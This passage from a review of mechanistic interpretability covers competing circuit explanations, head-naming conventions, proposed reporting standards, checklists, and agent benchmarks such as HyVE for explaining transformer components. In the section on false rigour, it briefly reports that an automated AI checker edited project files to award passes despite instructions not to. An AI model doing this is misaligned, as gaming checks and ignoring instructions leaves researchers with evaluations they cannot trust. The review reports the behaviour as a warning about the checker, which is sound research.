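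*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) studied similar questions in smaller models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. Each question has two steps, such as finding the film's main character (Simba) and then that character's uncle (Scar). For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with 12 random neurons never did.

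A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, including the empty one, and Yavuz tested them all. The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it:

| Model | Questions where the full group changed the preferred answer | Questions where separate subsets could each do so |
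|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's answer was less certain. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer's logit was less than 4 above the intermediate answer's, and in 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs testing on new cases. The search also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so it may have missed alternatives elsewhere in the model.

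Two analysts who found separate subsets of these neurons could easily each present theirs as the place where the model represents "Simba". Both would be right that their neurons can change the answer, and wrong only if they claimed that no others could. A single explanation, that several neurons carry overlapping information, would cover both findings.

It's less clear what information the neurons carry. Replacing their activations with those from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect is general disruption. The problem is clearer in an experiment on capital cities, where setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, and swapping these between questions changed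 almost nothing. The model depended on the neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they held information about any particular capital.

### How could a standard deal with several valid explanations?

A common proposal is to choose the simplest explanation. This removes needlessly complicated candidates, but in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues more than one remained. They also question whether it makes sense to reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges two minimal explanations, so a preference that respects the symmetry can't choose between them. A standard could still make analysts agree by adding an arbitrary convention, such as always reporting the neuron with the lower number.

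Requiring several kinds of test has worked better, since interchange interventions ruled out one of the two readings of P and Q. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework by Vilas and colleagues, based on lessons from cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers come to trust an explanation because it passes many different tests. Each test must be able to rule out some explanations, which an interchange intervention with an unrestricted map can't do. A standard like this would specify the tests and have analysts report every passing explanation they found, not just their favourite. For locating the circuit, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running the search at least three times and keeping only the edges that appear in most runs.

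Some of the disagreement disappears if equivalent explanations count as one. The four XOR formulas with perfect placements form two pairs, and negating some intermediate values turns one formula in each pair into the other, so counting them as four algorithms exaggerates the problem. But whether two explanations are equivalent depends on how much detail they include. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model whose output stays within a set error of the circuit's. At one extreme, the circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, which is accurate but useless. Changing the level of abstraction produces other valid interpretations.

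A standard would therefore have to fix the level of detail before anyone compares explanations, and define when two explanations are equivalent. The dispute over kappa shows why that definition matters, because circuits with the same average accuracy are equivalent by one measure and unrelated by another. Requiring explanations to make the same predictions for an agreed set of interventions would be stricter than comparing accuracy, and would let analysts ignore differences in wording.

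Others accept that different purposes call for different explanations. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict or control the model, even if it isn't the only one. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. People who believe that a network really runs one particular algorithm will find this unsatisfying. But as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, they need evidence that singles out that algorithm, so they still face the identifiability problem.

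If a standard took the pragmatic view, analysts would first state the purpose of an explanation and then test the explanation against that purpose. An engineer who wants to stop a model from repeating a name needs to know which components to change, and changing any one of several groups may work. An auditor who wants to know whether the model will fail on unfamiliar names needs an explanation that predicts those failures. Two explanations that work equally well on familiar names could still predict different failures on unfamiliar ones, and the auditor would then have to test the model on those names to choose between them.

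## Can explanations share a vocabulary and reporting rules?

To compare two explanations by their predictions, an auditor has to know exactly what each one claims. This is hard when analysts use the same words differently or leave out details of their experiments. Researchers have proposed shared labels for components and rules for what a paper should report and test.

### Names for attention heads

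Names for attention heads have spread informally, one paper at a time. "Previous-token head" and "induction head" come from studies of repeated text in 2021 and 2022, and "name mover" comes from the IOI study. Nobody designed these names as a set, and they describe different kinds of properties. A previous-token head is named for where it attends, a name mover for what it copies, an S-inhibition head for its effect on other heads, and a backup head for the conditions in which it becomes active. A single head can fit several names, so two analysts may label it differently even if they agree on what it does.

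One name can cover several claims. "Induction head" might mean any head that attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, only heads that also raise the attended token's logit, or only heads that depend on a previous-token head. Each definition needs a different experiment. Barez and colleagues also note that the mechanism behind induction is more complex in larger models.

Names also go out of date, as "negative name mover" did when researchers found that head 10.7 suppresses other words too. Older papers still use the old names, so a reader who searches for the newer term "copy suppression" may miss earlier work on the same head.

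Terms for judging explanations also vary. In the MIB benchmark, faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's preference for the right answer. Lan and colleagues define it as how closely a proposed algorithm matches the network under interventions. A circuit could therefore score highly in the first sense while its explanation scores badly in the second. Barez and colleagues use "attribution faithfulness" to mean whether a method's importance scores for components match the effects of intervening on them. Lan and colleagues also define a feature as part of the proposed algorithm, whereas researchers working on attribution graphs use the word for a unit inside the network.

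### Five role tags

Khan and colleagues wrote a fixed list of five role labels so that they could automatically score explanations in a benchmark of 84 small circuits. They knew what each of the 163 components did because the circuits carry out known programs. They gave each component one label and a short note about what it does in its task.

| Role tag | Definition | Example | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
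| Indicator | Detects a property of a single token and outputs a yes-or-no signal | Marks every token that is an "x" | 15 |
| Aggregator | Reduces information from several positions to one quantity | Computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another, chosen by location | Copies the first token to the third position | 11 |
| Mapper | Transforms the information at each position separately into a new value | Doubles the number at each position | 72 |
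| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals into one | Subtracts one count from another | 33 |

The first two examples come from one circuit in the benchmark, and the other three are simple illustrations. Given the text "x a x", an MLP layer in that circuit marks the tokens 1, 0, 1. At each token, an attention head in the next layer averages the marks so far, which gives 1, 1/2 and 2/3.

The tags for this circuit, an indicator followed by an aggregator, would also fit a circuit that counts vowels. Such general tags make it easy to compare circuits and to score a tag as right or wrong. But a reader who sees only the tags doesn't know what the circuit detects or whether it computes a count or a fraction. The notes supply this information, but someone has to judge whether differently worded notes mean the same thing.

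A correct tag can also be weak evidence of understanding. In this benchmark, every aggregator and router is an attention head, and every indicator, mapper and combiner is an MLP layer. Labelling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper, without running any experiments, would match 104 of the 163 reference tags (64%). The language models that Khan and colleagues tested matched between 67% and 79% of them.

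Khan and colleagues write that the list is specific to their benchmark and isn't meant to cover everything a transformer component can do. They left out IOI because language models may have memorised its published explanation, but the IOI circuit has components that the tags don't describe well. "Router" is the closest tag for both a name mover, which copies a name from one position to another, and a negative name mover, which has the opposite effect on the name's logit. A duplicate token head resembles an indicator, but it compares two positions, while an indicator examines only one. More tags would cover these cases, but a longer list would probably create more borderline cases for analysts to disagree about.

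A description with fixed parts could be a compromise. Khan and colleagues instruct their agent to specify what a component computes, which positions or tokens it works on, and what it contributes to later components. An analyst could write that head 9.9 in IOI copies the name it attends to, works at the final word and mostly attends to "Mary", and raises the logit of "Mary". Two analysts could then compare their accounts part by part. The agent gets the list of tags only after testing its hypotheses, so the list can't limit what it looks for. Human analysts could work in the same order.

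The description should also state which inputs it covers. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, with a neuron that helps it choose the masculine form in Spanish. On this text, the descriptions "responds to doctors" and "responds to men" make the same predictions, but only the first would mean that the model infers a person's gender from their job. If the analyst reports which inputs were tested, readers can see that either description could still be right.

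### What could a standard cover?

Standards for explanations can cover reporting, procedure or content. A reporting standard specifies what authors must disclose, such as their prompts, ablation method and failed tests. A procedural standard specifies which tests they must run and how. A content standard governs what the explanation says, including its vocabulary, its level of detail and the parts that make up a role description.

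Lan and colleagues cite precedents from three other fields, which together cover all three kinds of standard. In biology, a 2001 standard called MIAME lists the minimum information that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. In medicine, GRADE is a procedure for rating the certainty of evidence. In software engineering, High Integrity C++ restricts how programmers write code for cars and aircraft, so it governs the product itself. Lan and colleagues describe what these standards require but don't give figures for how much they improved the work.

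### Tracking claims after publication

Much of the checking in mechanistic interpretability happens outside papers. For example, a researcher tested the IOI explanation with causal scrubbing and reported the result in a comment on a blog post. Lan and colleagues observe that such results are scattered across forums, social media and private messages, where newcomers can't easily find them and some may be deleted.

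One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post replications, negative results, unfinished experiments and criticisms at any time, to supplement peer review. The platform would also host proposed guidelines, such as a rule that every circuit study should run a certain test. Researchers would argue for or against each guideline and link to experiments as evidence, and professional auditors could then use the results.

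The platform would also track what each claim depends on, down to a particular plot or experiment. Suppose an explanation of IOI in Pythia-160M relies on the claim that head 2.6 is a previous-token head. If someone reports that the head often doesn't show this pattern on ordinary text, the platform would lower the explanation's confidence score and alert the people who follow it. Software would estimate the new score using weighted logical rules, and people would decide whether to accept it. Because researchers could disagree about what a claim depends on, Lan and colleagues would let each of them keep a separate version of the dependencies, so the same claim could have different scores in different versions.

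Lan and colleagues show how an auditor would use guidelines by describing an imaginary study of a model that labels patient descriptions as urgent or not urgent. In this study, researchers patch components and measure the probability of "urgent". The auditor confirms that the code works and the prompts are sensible, then repeats the analysis using the difference between the logits of "urgent" and "non urgent". Several components that had seemed important now have little effect.

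The two measures can disagree because a word's probability depends on the logits of every word in the vocabulary. Suppose a patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 40% and that of "non urgent" from 10% to 20%. The probability measure shows a large effect, but the logit difference hasn't changed because "urgent" is still twice as likely as "non urgent".

This audit would catch a badly chosen metric but might miss a wrong role description. Lan and colleagues suggest four criteria for circuits: the circuit preserves the behaviour, changes outside it don't affect the behaviour, it contains nothing unnecessary, and it still works on new kinds of data. None of these covers the component descriptions. The platform also has no users yet, and the team plans to look for them through surveys and workshops.

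### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists usually have to. For example, if an economist compares the wages of people who took a training course with those of people who didn't, the difference measures the effect of the course only if the two groups would otherwise have earned about the same, which the wage data can't establish.

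Lin and Liu distinguish validation from identification. A validation measure shows what changed when the analyst intervened, while identification assumptions are the conditions under which that change shows the proposed mechanism is the cause. For activation patching, they list three assumptions: the circuit includes every causal pathway, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour in question. The second matters in the IOI circuit, where other heads took over when researchers ablated the name movers.

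Other methods have their own assumptions. An analyst who explains a behaviour with features from a sparse autoencoder assumes that these features are the model's own units rather than one of many ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues that found about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. The earlier papers that relied on this assumption did not state it, so readers had no warning that it might fail.

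Under the proposed rule, authors would have to:

1. State in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim or only reporting an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the results change if it fails, or describe a finding that would count against it.
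5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers, including the IOI study and the ACDC paper. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None tested an assumption directly, but three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as causal evidence without stating the assumptions that link the two, and three did so to some extent. The other two kept validation and identification separate, and both were written to expose failures in validation methods.

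The team chose these papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. The coding also depends on what counts as a test. The coder marked Huang and colleagues' paper "no" for falsifiability, although most of it consists of tests that neuron descriptions could fail.

A second audit, which covered 30 papers and used two coders, also found no dedicated sections on assumptions. This result adds little evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not check the main text for such a section.

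The coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.26. They disagreed about whether an informal remark on limitations counts as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement supports their proposal, because clear statements would have been easier to code. The disagreement also suggests that reviewers would struggle to apply the rule without a precise definition of disclosure.

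### Criteria for choosing between explanations

Two explanations can both state their assumptions and still conflict. *Evaluating Explanations* takes criteria for choosing between them from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science, and calls them explanatory virtues. It treats three as especially important. A fruitful explanation predicts observations that nobody had when they proposed it. A simple one uses few entities or takes little information to state. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit can improve the following score:

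score = log(probability of the data given the explanation) − complexity

This penalises explanations that analysts keep by adding an exception for every contradictory result. Each exception may improve the fit, but it also makes the explanation more complex.

Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how well an explanation connects separate observations:

co-explanation = log[P(all observations) / product of P(each observation)]

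All the probabilities assume that the explanation is true. Suppose it makes each of two observations 50% likely. If the observations are independent under the explanation, both together are 25% likely. If the explanation instead makes the pair 40% likely, the ratio of 40% to 25% is 1.6, and the co-explanation is the natural log of that ratio, about 0.47.

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small shows how these criteria could favour one account over another. The "negative name mover" and copy suppression accounts both fit the head's behaviour on the IOI prompts. Copy suppression also predicts what the head does in ordinary text and explains its anti-induction behaviour, so it is more fruitful and connects more observations.

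*Evaluating Explanations* rates circuit explanations highly on accuracy and falsifiability but poorly on co-explanation, unification and the use of general laws. Researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and don't usually prefer explanations that reuse the same parts across related tasks. The comparison of IOI with Colored Objects is an exception.

The formulas are hard to apply to most published explanations. A role description written in prose doesn't give a probability for each observation, so someone would first have to turn it into a model that does. There is also no agreed measure of simplicity. An analyst could count the entities in an explanation, the bits needed to write it down or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures may rank two explanations differently. The paper's own ratings are judgements on a three-level scale and apply to whole methods,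 so they couldn't be used to settle a dispute about one circuit.

### Five dimensions of evaluation

Barez and colleagues describe both the virtues and the platform as largely conceptual, and propose a five-dimension framework with specific measures. They argue that a good method should do well on all five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
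| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which an intervention has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds or paraphrased prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Share of the intervention's total effect that falls on the target behaviour |
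| Human interpretability | Can people understand and use the explanation? | Increase in the share of model errors that people can fix |

The table's measure of causal validity is specificity. If ablating a circuit changes the IOI score by 3 and the scores on two control tasks by 0.5 each, its specificity is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 0.75. A low value would suggest that the circuit does something many tasks depend on.

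Under the framework, researchers would define the behaviour, choose baselines such as random components, repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings, and report all five dimensions, including failures. This would make it harder to publish only favourable results. Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point and acknowledge that its thresholds may be arbitrary and that a full evaluation may require too many resources for large studies.

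Human interpretability is the only dimension sure to test the role descriptions in a circuit, and it is one of the most expensive to measure. In one of its tasks, several people write explanations independently and researchers measure how closely the explanations agree. Running this task on the components of one circuit would provide the missing evidence on how often analysts reach the same explanation.

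The calls for standards are not fully independent, because Fazl Barez co-wrote the survey, the platform proposal and the paper in which Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

### What checklists find

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) applies a checklist to 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers. The checklist covers coherence (whether the methods, results and conclusions fit together), reproducibility, and whether the findings generalise to new models or data.

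The team built an automated checker, MechEvalAgent, which reads the report and runs the code. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. The most common coherence failure was a missing measure of uncertainty, such as error bars.

Some of the failures were serious. One agent replicated the IOI study and concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the full model's, meaning that the circuit alone gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit than the right one. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit that predicts acronyms, while the checker got 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Among the human projects, one repository lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments, and another contained a notebook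 that wouldn't open.

Other failures were minor, so the 90% figure doesn't mean nearly all the findings were wrong. A project failed if it missed a single item, and one item penalised repeated code. Each item had to pass in all three of the checker's runs. The agents often made coding errors that they fixed a few steps later. With only ten human projects, the results are also weak evidence about published research in general.

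Three of the paper's authors applied the same checklist by hand, one person per project. They averaged 2.2 hours per project, and often took more than 3.35 hours for the human repositories. The checker usually took less than 30 minutes for the agents' projects and about an hour for the human ones. People found 87 failures. The checker found 67 of these and another 51 that people had missed, so it caught 86% of the 138 failures found in total, compared with 63% for people.

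Some of the extra 51 came from different readings of the checklist, so not all are clear mistakes by the people. For example, the checker counted copied blocks of code as redundant and the people didn't. People rated the checker's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but the raters were the same three authors. In one of the 20 failures that only people found, an agent had misleadingly presented a neuron's effect on one translation task as an average over all the tasks.

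The full checker, which runs the code, agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when Bai and colleagues let it read only the report, or read the code without running it. A reporting rule requiring authors to publish working code would therefore help reviewers more than one requiring only a fuller description.

The checklist gives less attention to whether the explanation is right. One item covers whether tests confirm the proposed function of every component in the circuit, but Bai and colleagues didn't apply it to the human projects because it belongs to a group that checks whether an agent followed its instructions. Those projects could therefore pass every item applied to them without anyone checking their descriptions of what the components do.

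### Should researchers standardise now or wait?

One argument for waiting is that early rules could lock in methods or terms that soon become obsolete. A list of component types written in 2022 would have consisted mostly of attention heads and been little use for the attribution graphs of 2025, which are made of features. Lan and colleagues reply that general methods such as activation patching have lasted, and that the community can keep revising its guidelines. They also warn that if the field waits, its results may become too varied to organise later.

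The reply works better for some standards than for others. A requirement to report the prompts, the ablation method and the failed tests would have suited both attention heads in 2022 and features in 2025. Requiring a particular ablation method could have spread a poor choice, such as the averages that at first hid the importance of the duplicate token heads in IOI. It might not have produced much agreement either, since most pairs of analyses in Mahale's experiment still disagreed when they used the same ablation method. The risk of lock-in is greatest for a fixed vocabulary, because analysts may stop looking for roles that have no label.

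Regulation makes shared reporting rules more urgent, because companies may offer interpretability results as evidence of compliance before researchers have agreed on how to judge them. Lan and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but doesn't specify how transparent that is. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has told lenders to identify the specific behaviour responsible when they refuse someone credit because of their spending.

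Some researchers may feel that an explanation is good if it lets an engineer change the model's behaviour as intended. Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define success and check that the test cases resemble real use. This supports standard tests, but it doesn't show that every useful intervention needs a standard explanation.

The other main worry is false rigour, where authors learn to pass the checklist and readers mistake a pass for a sound explanation. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate and want reviewers to learn how to recognise it. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines should set minimum requirements and be only one part of an assessment. Both replies depend on reviewers using the rules with judgement, and neither paper tests whether they would.

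Bai and colleagues provide some evidence for this worry. In early runs, their checker sometimes edited a project's files so it could award a pass, despite instructions not to. They also observed informally that the checker can find even more problems without the checklist. They used the checklist anyway because it let them compare projects and reviewers.

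## Can agents explain components when the right answer is known?

A checklist can catch missing code or a badly chosen metric, but grading a description of a component's role requires already knowing how the network works. A language model may remember published circuits, as Haklay and colleagues warn, so Khan and colleagues built their benchmark from small networks that other researchers had trained to follow known programs.

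### Building a network with a known circuit

One of these networks computes the running fraction of letters that are "x", so "x a x" gives 1, 1/2 and 2/3. Its program first marks each "x" and then averages the marks.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights without training. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. The compiler turns each operation on single positions into an MLP layer and each operation that combines positions into an attention head. It then places these in the network so that each comes after those it depends on. Each variable gets its own dimensions of the residual stream. In the running-fraction network, 12 of the stream's 14 dimensions hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the fractions.

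An analyst could read the variables of this network straight from the residual stream, which is rarely possible in a trained transformer. Most of the compiled weights are also zero. To get more natural networks with the same structure, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. They matched each compiled component with a component in the same layer of the new network, which also had spare attention heads. The training had three goals:

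1. The network gives the right output.
2. If the researchers swap a matched component's activation for its activation on another input, the output changes just as it does after the same swap in the compiled network.
3. If they swap the activation of an unmatched component, the output stays the same.

When Gupta and colleagues left out the third goal, unmatched components also affected the output, so the intended circuit wasn't the whole circuit. With all three goals, their 16 main networks passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. These networks' weights are distributed much like those of ordinary trained transformers. ACDC, the circuit-finding algorithm, also behaves more like it does on ordinary transformers when run on these networks than when run on compiled ones.

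Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may still be "not entirely true", because setting the output of unmatched components to zero (zero ablation) had an effect, although replacing it with its average did not. They also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

Khan and colleagues' benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 of these networks. Their circuits average about two components each, and the largest has ten. The team wrote the reference tag and note for each component by looking up which program variable that component was trained to compute.

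### How the agent works

Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), gets the list of components in the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It doesn't get the program or a description of the task. A language model carries out these steps:

1. **Observe.** It plans what to measure about one component, such as its attention pattern, and writes and runs Python code to measure it.
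2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes a role for the component, based on the observations and the examples.
3. **Test.** It designs an intervention, predicts the result and runs the experiment. It then decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, and is told to treat an ambiguous result as a refutation.
4. **Revise.** After a refutation, it proposes a new hypothesis. If the third one also fails, it keeps that one as a tentative explanation and moves on.
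5. **Classify.** After going through all the components, it gives each one a role tag and a one-sentence description.
6. **Summarise.** It describes how information flows through the circuit and states what task the network performs.

Khan and colleagues follow Claude Sonnet 4.6 through these steps for the first MLP layer of the running-fraction network. The agent compared the layer's output vectors for different letters. The vectors for "x" were about 2.65 away from those for other letters, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 away from each other. The agent therefore proposed that the layer detects whether a token is "x".

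To test this, the agent patched the layer's output for another letter into the position of an "x", and did the reverse. If the hypothesis is right, patching the first letter of "x a x" should change the outputs to 0, 0 and 1/3. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 normally means the output changes completely to what the other letter would have produced. The agent tagged the layer as an indicator, and its description closely matched the reference.

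The attention head that averages the marks was harder to describe. In one attempt, the agent correctly wrote that the head computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends preferentially to "x". In the program, every position has equal weight. If each "x" had twice the weight of other letters, the average at the end of "x a x" would be 4/5 instead of 2/3, so the description was scored as partly correct. One planned test was to replace the head's output with an average. This could show that the fraction depends on the head, but not how the head weights the letters.

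Here the reference may be unreliable. Training matched the effects of swapping the head's output but didn't directly control the attention weights, so the trained head could weight the letters differently from the program. We would have to measure its attention pattern to know whether the agent was wrong.

### Scoring the explanations

Khan and colleagues report four measures. Tag accuracy is the share of components whose tag matches the reference. Description quality is the average score a judge model gives after comparing each description with the reference note (0 for wrong, 1 for partly correct, 2 for correct), rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Task accuracy is the share of networks whose overall task the agent describes correctly, according to judge models. Code success is the share of the agent's code runs that finish without an error.

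| Model running HyVE | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Code success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

Description quality is the most informative of these measures for the explanatory step. Qwen's tag accuracy is barely above the 0.64 that fixed guesses for heads and MLP layers would get, and its descriptions show that it understood much less than the other models. Even the best models got only a little more than half of the available credit for their descriptions. The three commercial models cost only $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit.

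Two judge models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored every answer, and the lower score counted. Khan and colleagues chose this rule because they consider it worse to credit a false claim than to undervalue an incomplete one. The rule also limits how much a model can gain if it favours its own answers when judging.

Requiring both judges to accept an explanation lowers the scores when they disagree. For example, one judge accepted 73% of GPT-5.4's task descriptions and the other accepted 67%, but the reported score is 63%, the share that both accepted. About 77% were accepted by at least one judge.

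To check the judges, two computer science graduate students scored 110 component descriptions and 62 task descriptions from GPT-5.4 and Claude without knowing which model wrote them. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80 for component descriptions and 0.96 for task descriptions. The kappa for component descriptions was weighted so that a disagreement between 0 and 2 counted more than one between 1 and 2. When the team compared the lower human score with the lower judge score, kappa was 0.75 for component descriptions and 0.86 for task descriptions.

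This is good evidence that the scoring is consistent, but not that analysts agree on explanations. Both students had the reference note and only had to decide whether another text matched it. They might have disagreed much more if they had each studied the network and written their own description. They did disagree more when they judged whether the agent's planned experiments would properly test its hypotheses, a question with no reference answer. Kappa was 0.46 on this question, and 0.37 on a smaller set covering all four models.

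### Where the agent goes wrong

The commercial models' hypotheses usually fitted their observations. One of the researchers checked 17 components for each model. The observations fully supported the hypothesis in 16 cases each for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, but in only seven for Qwen, which often added details it had not observed.

One such hypothesis concerned a network that labels words as spam or not. The agent saw that an MLP layer had high, stable activations, mostly from a few neurons, and proposed that the layer detects spam patterns by combining features from earlier tokens. Nothing in the observation suggested this, and an MLP layer can't combine information from different positions by itself. The agent then planned to patch the layer and ablate a single neuron, but neither test would have checked the claim about earlier tokens.

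Even when a hypothesis fitted the observations, the planned test was often incomplete. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4's plans averaged 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. The smaller differences may not be meaningful, given how much the raters disagreed about plans. The judge models also rated GPT-5.4's plans highest by a wide margin.

GPT-5.4 lost much of this advantage because its code failed about half the time. Common errors across the models included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing library functions and failing to account for a special token at the start that shifts every position by one. Some runs failed only because the agent hadn't saved its results under the required name. Khan and colleagues think better tools could prevent many of these failures without changing how the agent reasons.

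An agent whose code runs reliably can still describe a circuit's task incorrectly. When the team ran each model three times on 31 of the circuits, 95% of Claude's code runs succeeded, compared with 64% of Gemini's. But Gemini described the task correctly for 86% of the circuits and Claude for 72%.

### How much do the experiments help?

To find out what each stage contributes, Khan and colleagues ran HyVE without the observation stage and then without the testing stage.

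| Model | Task accuracy: full / no observation / no testing | Description quality: full / no observation / no testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 / 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.47 / 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 / 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.52 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.21 / 0.24 |

Both stages helped Claude and Gemini, but testing raised description quality by at most 0.07, so most of the quality came from observations and educated guesses. For GPT-5.4, the changes in task accuracy were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. Khan and colleagues argue that testing is necessary anyway, because an untested guess isn't an established explanation even if it matches the reference.

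They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with the same Claude model and information as HyVE but without its fixed steps. Claude Code ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observations alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. HyVE did better on tags and descriptions, but both had the same task accuracy, 0.767.

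Task accuracy is a weak measure of whether an agent understands a circuit, because the agent may be able to infer the task from the examples. HyVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples over its own account of the mechanism if the two conflict. None of the comparisons shows how well the models would have done with only the examples.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues ran that kind of comparison on a different problem in *Pando*. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. A system built on GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions by each model and predicted others. For models that had not learned to explain their decisions, its accuracy was 75.0% from the examples alone. Adding the output of the best interpretability method raised this to 79.7%, while adding that of a circuit-tracing tool lowered it to 73.3%. When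 a rule depended on only one fact, the examples alone gave 94.4% accuracy. A similar baseline for HyVE would show how much of its task accuracy comes from studying the network.

### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on part of an ordinary language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model can complete prompts such as "42+20+15=" in a single step. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had found in *All for One* that it does nearly all the computation specific to a particular sum at the last token of the prompt, so they named the circuit All-for-One.

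They found the circuit by restricting the model in stages. First, they replaced each token's vector after the early layers with its average over prompts that had the same token but different numbers elsewhere. This keeps general information about the token and the kind of problem, but removes information about the other numbers. The model still worked when they did this for the first 15 of its 32 layers, but not for the first 16. Next, they let only the last token read from the others, and found that it needed to do so only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from zero). With all these restrictions, the model still correctly answered 99.5% of the three-number additions it had originally got right.

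Mamidanna and colleagues didn't say what each component does, so Khan and colleagues ran interventions on 99 prompts to write their own reference for ten components. Head 16.21 brings the first number to the last token, and removing its output there reduced accuracy from 100% to 19%. Head 15.13 does the same for the second number, and removing it reduced accuracy to 37%.

The model has backup routes for the third number. Removing the main head for that number, 15.3, left accuracy at 75%. Also removing head 15.31 reduced it to 41%, and removing head 16.1 as well reduced it to 12%. Another component, an MLP layer in the middle of the model, helps with the calculation. To see whether the agents would be misled, the team also included four late components that seem to point to the answer under the logit lens but make almost no difference when removed.

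Three people rated the descriptions, and the majority decided each score.

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

For head 16.1, the loop of testing and revising worked. The agent first proposed that the head was a main route for the third number, but ablating it had no effect. The agent then proposed that the head was a backup and removed it together with heads 15.3 and 15.31, and accuracy fell further. Without the failed test, the agent would have kept a plausible but wrong description.

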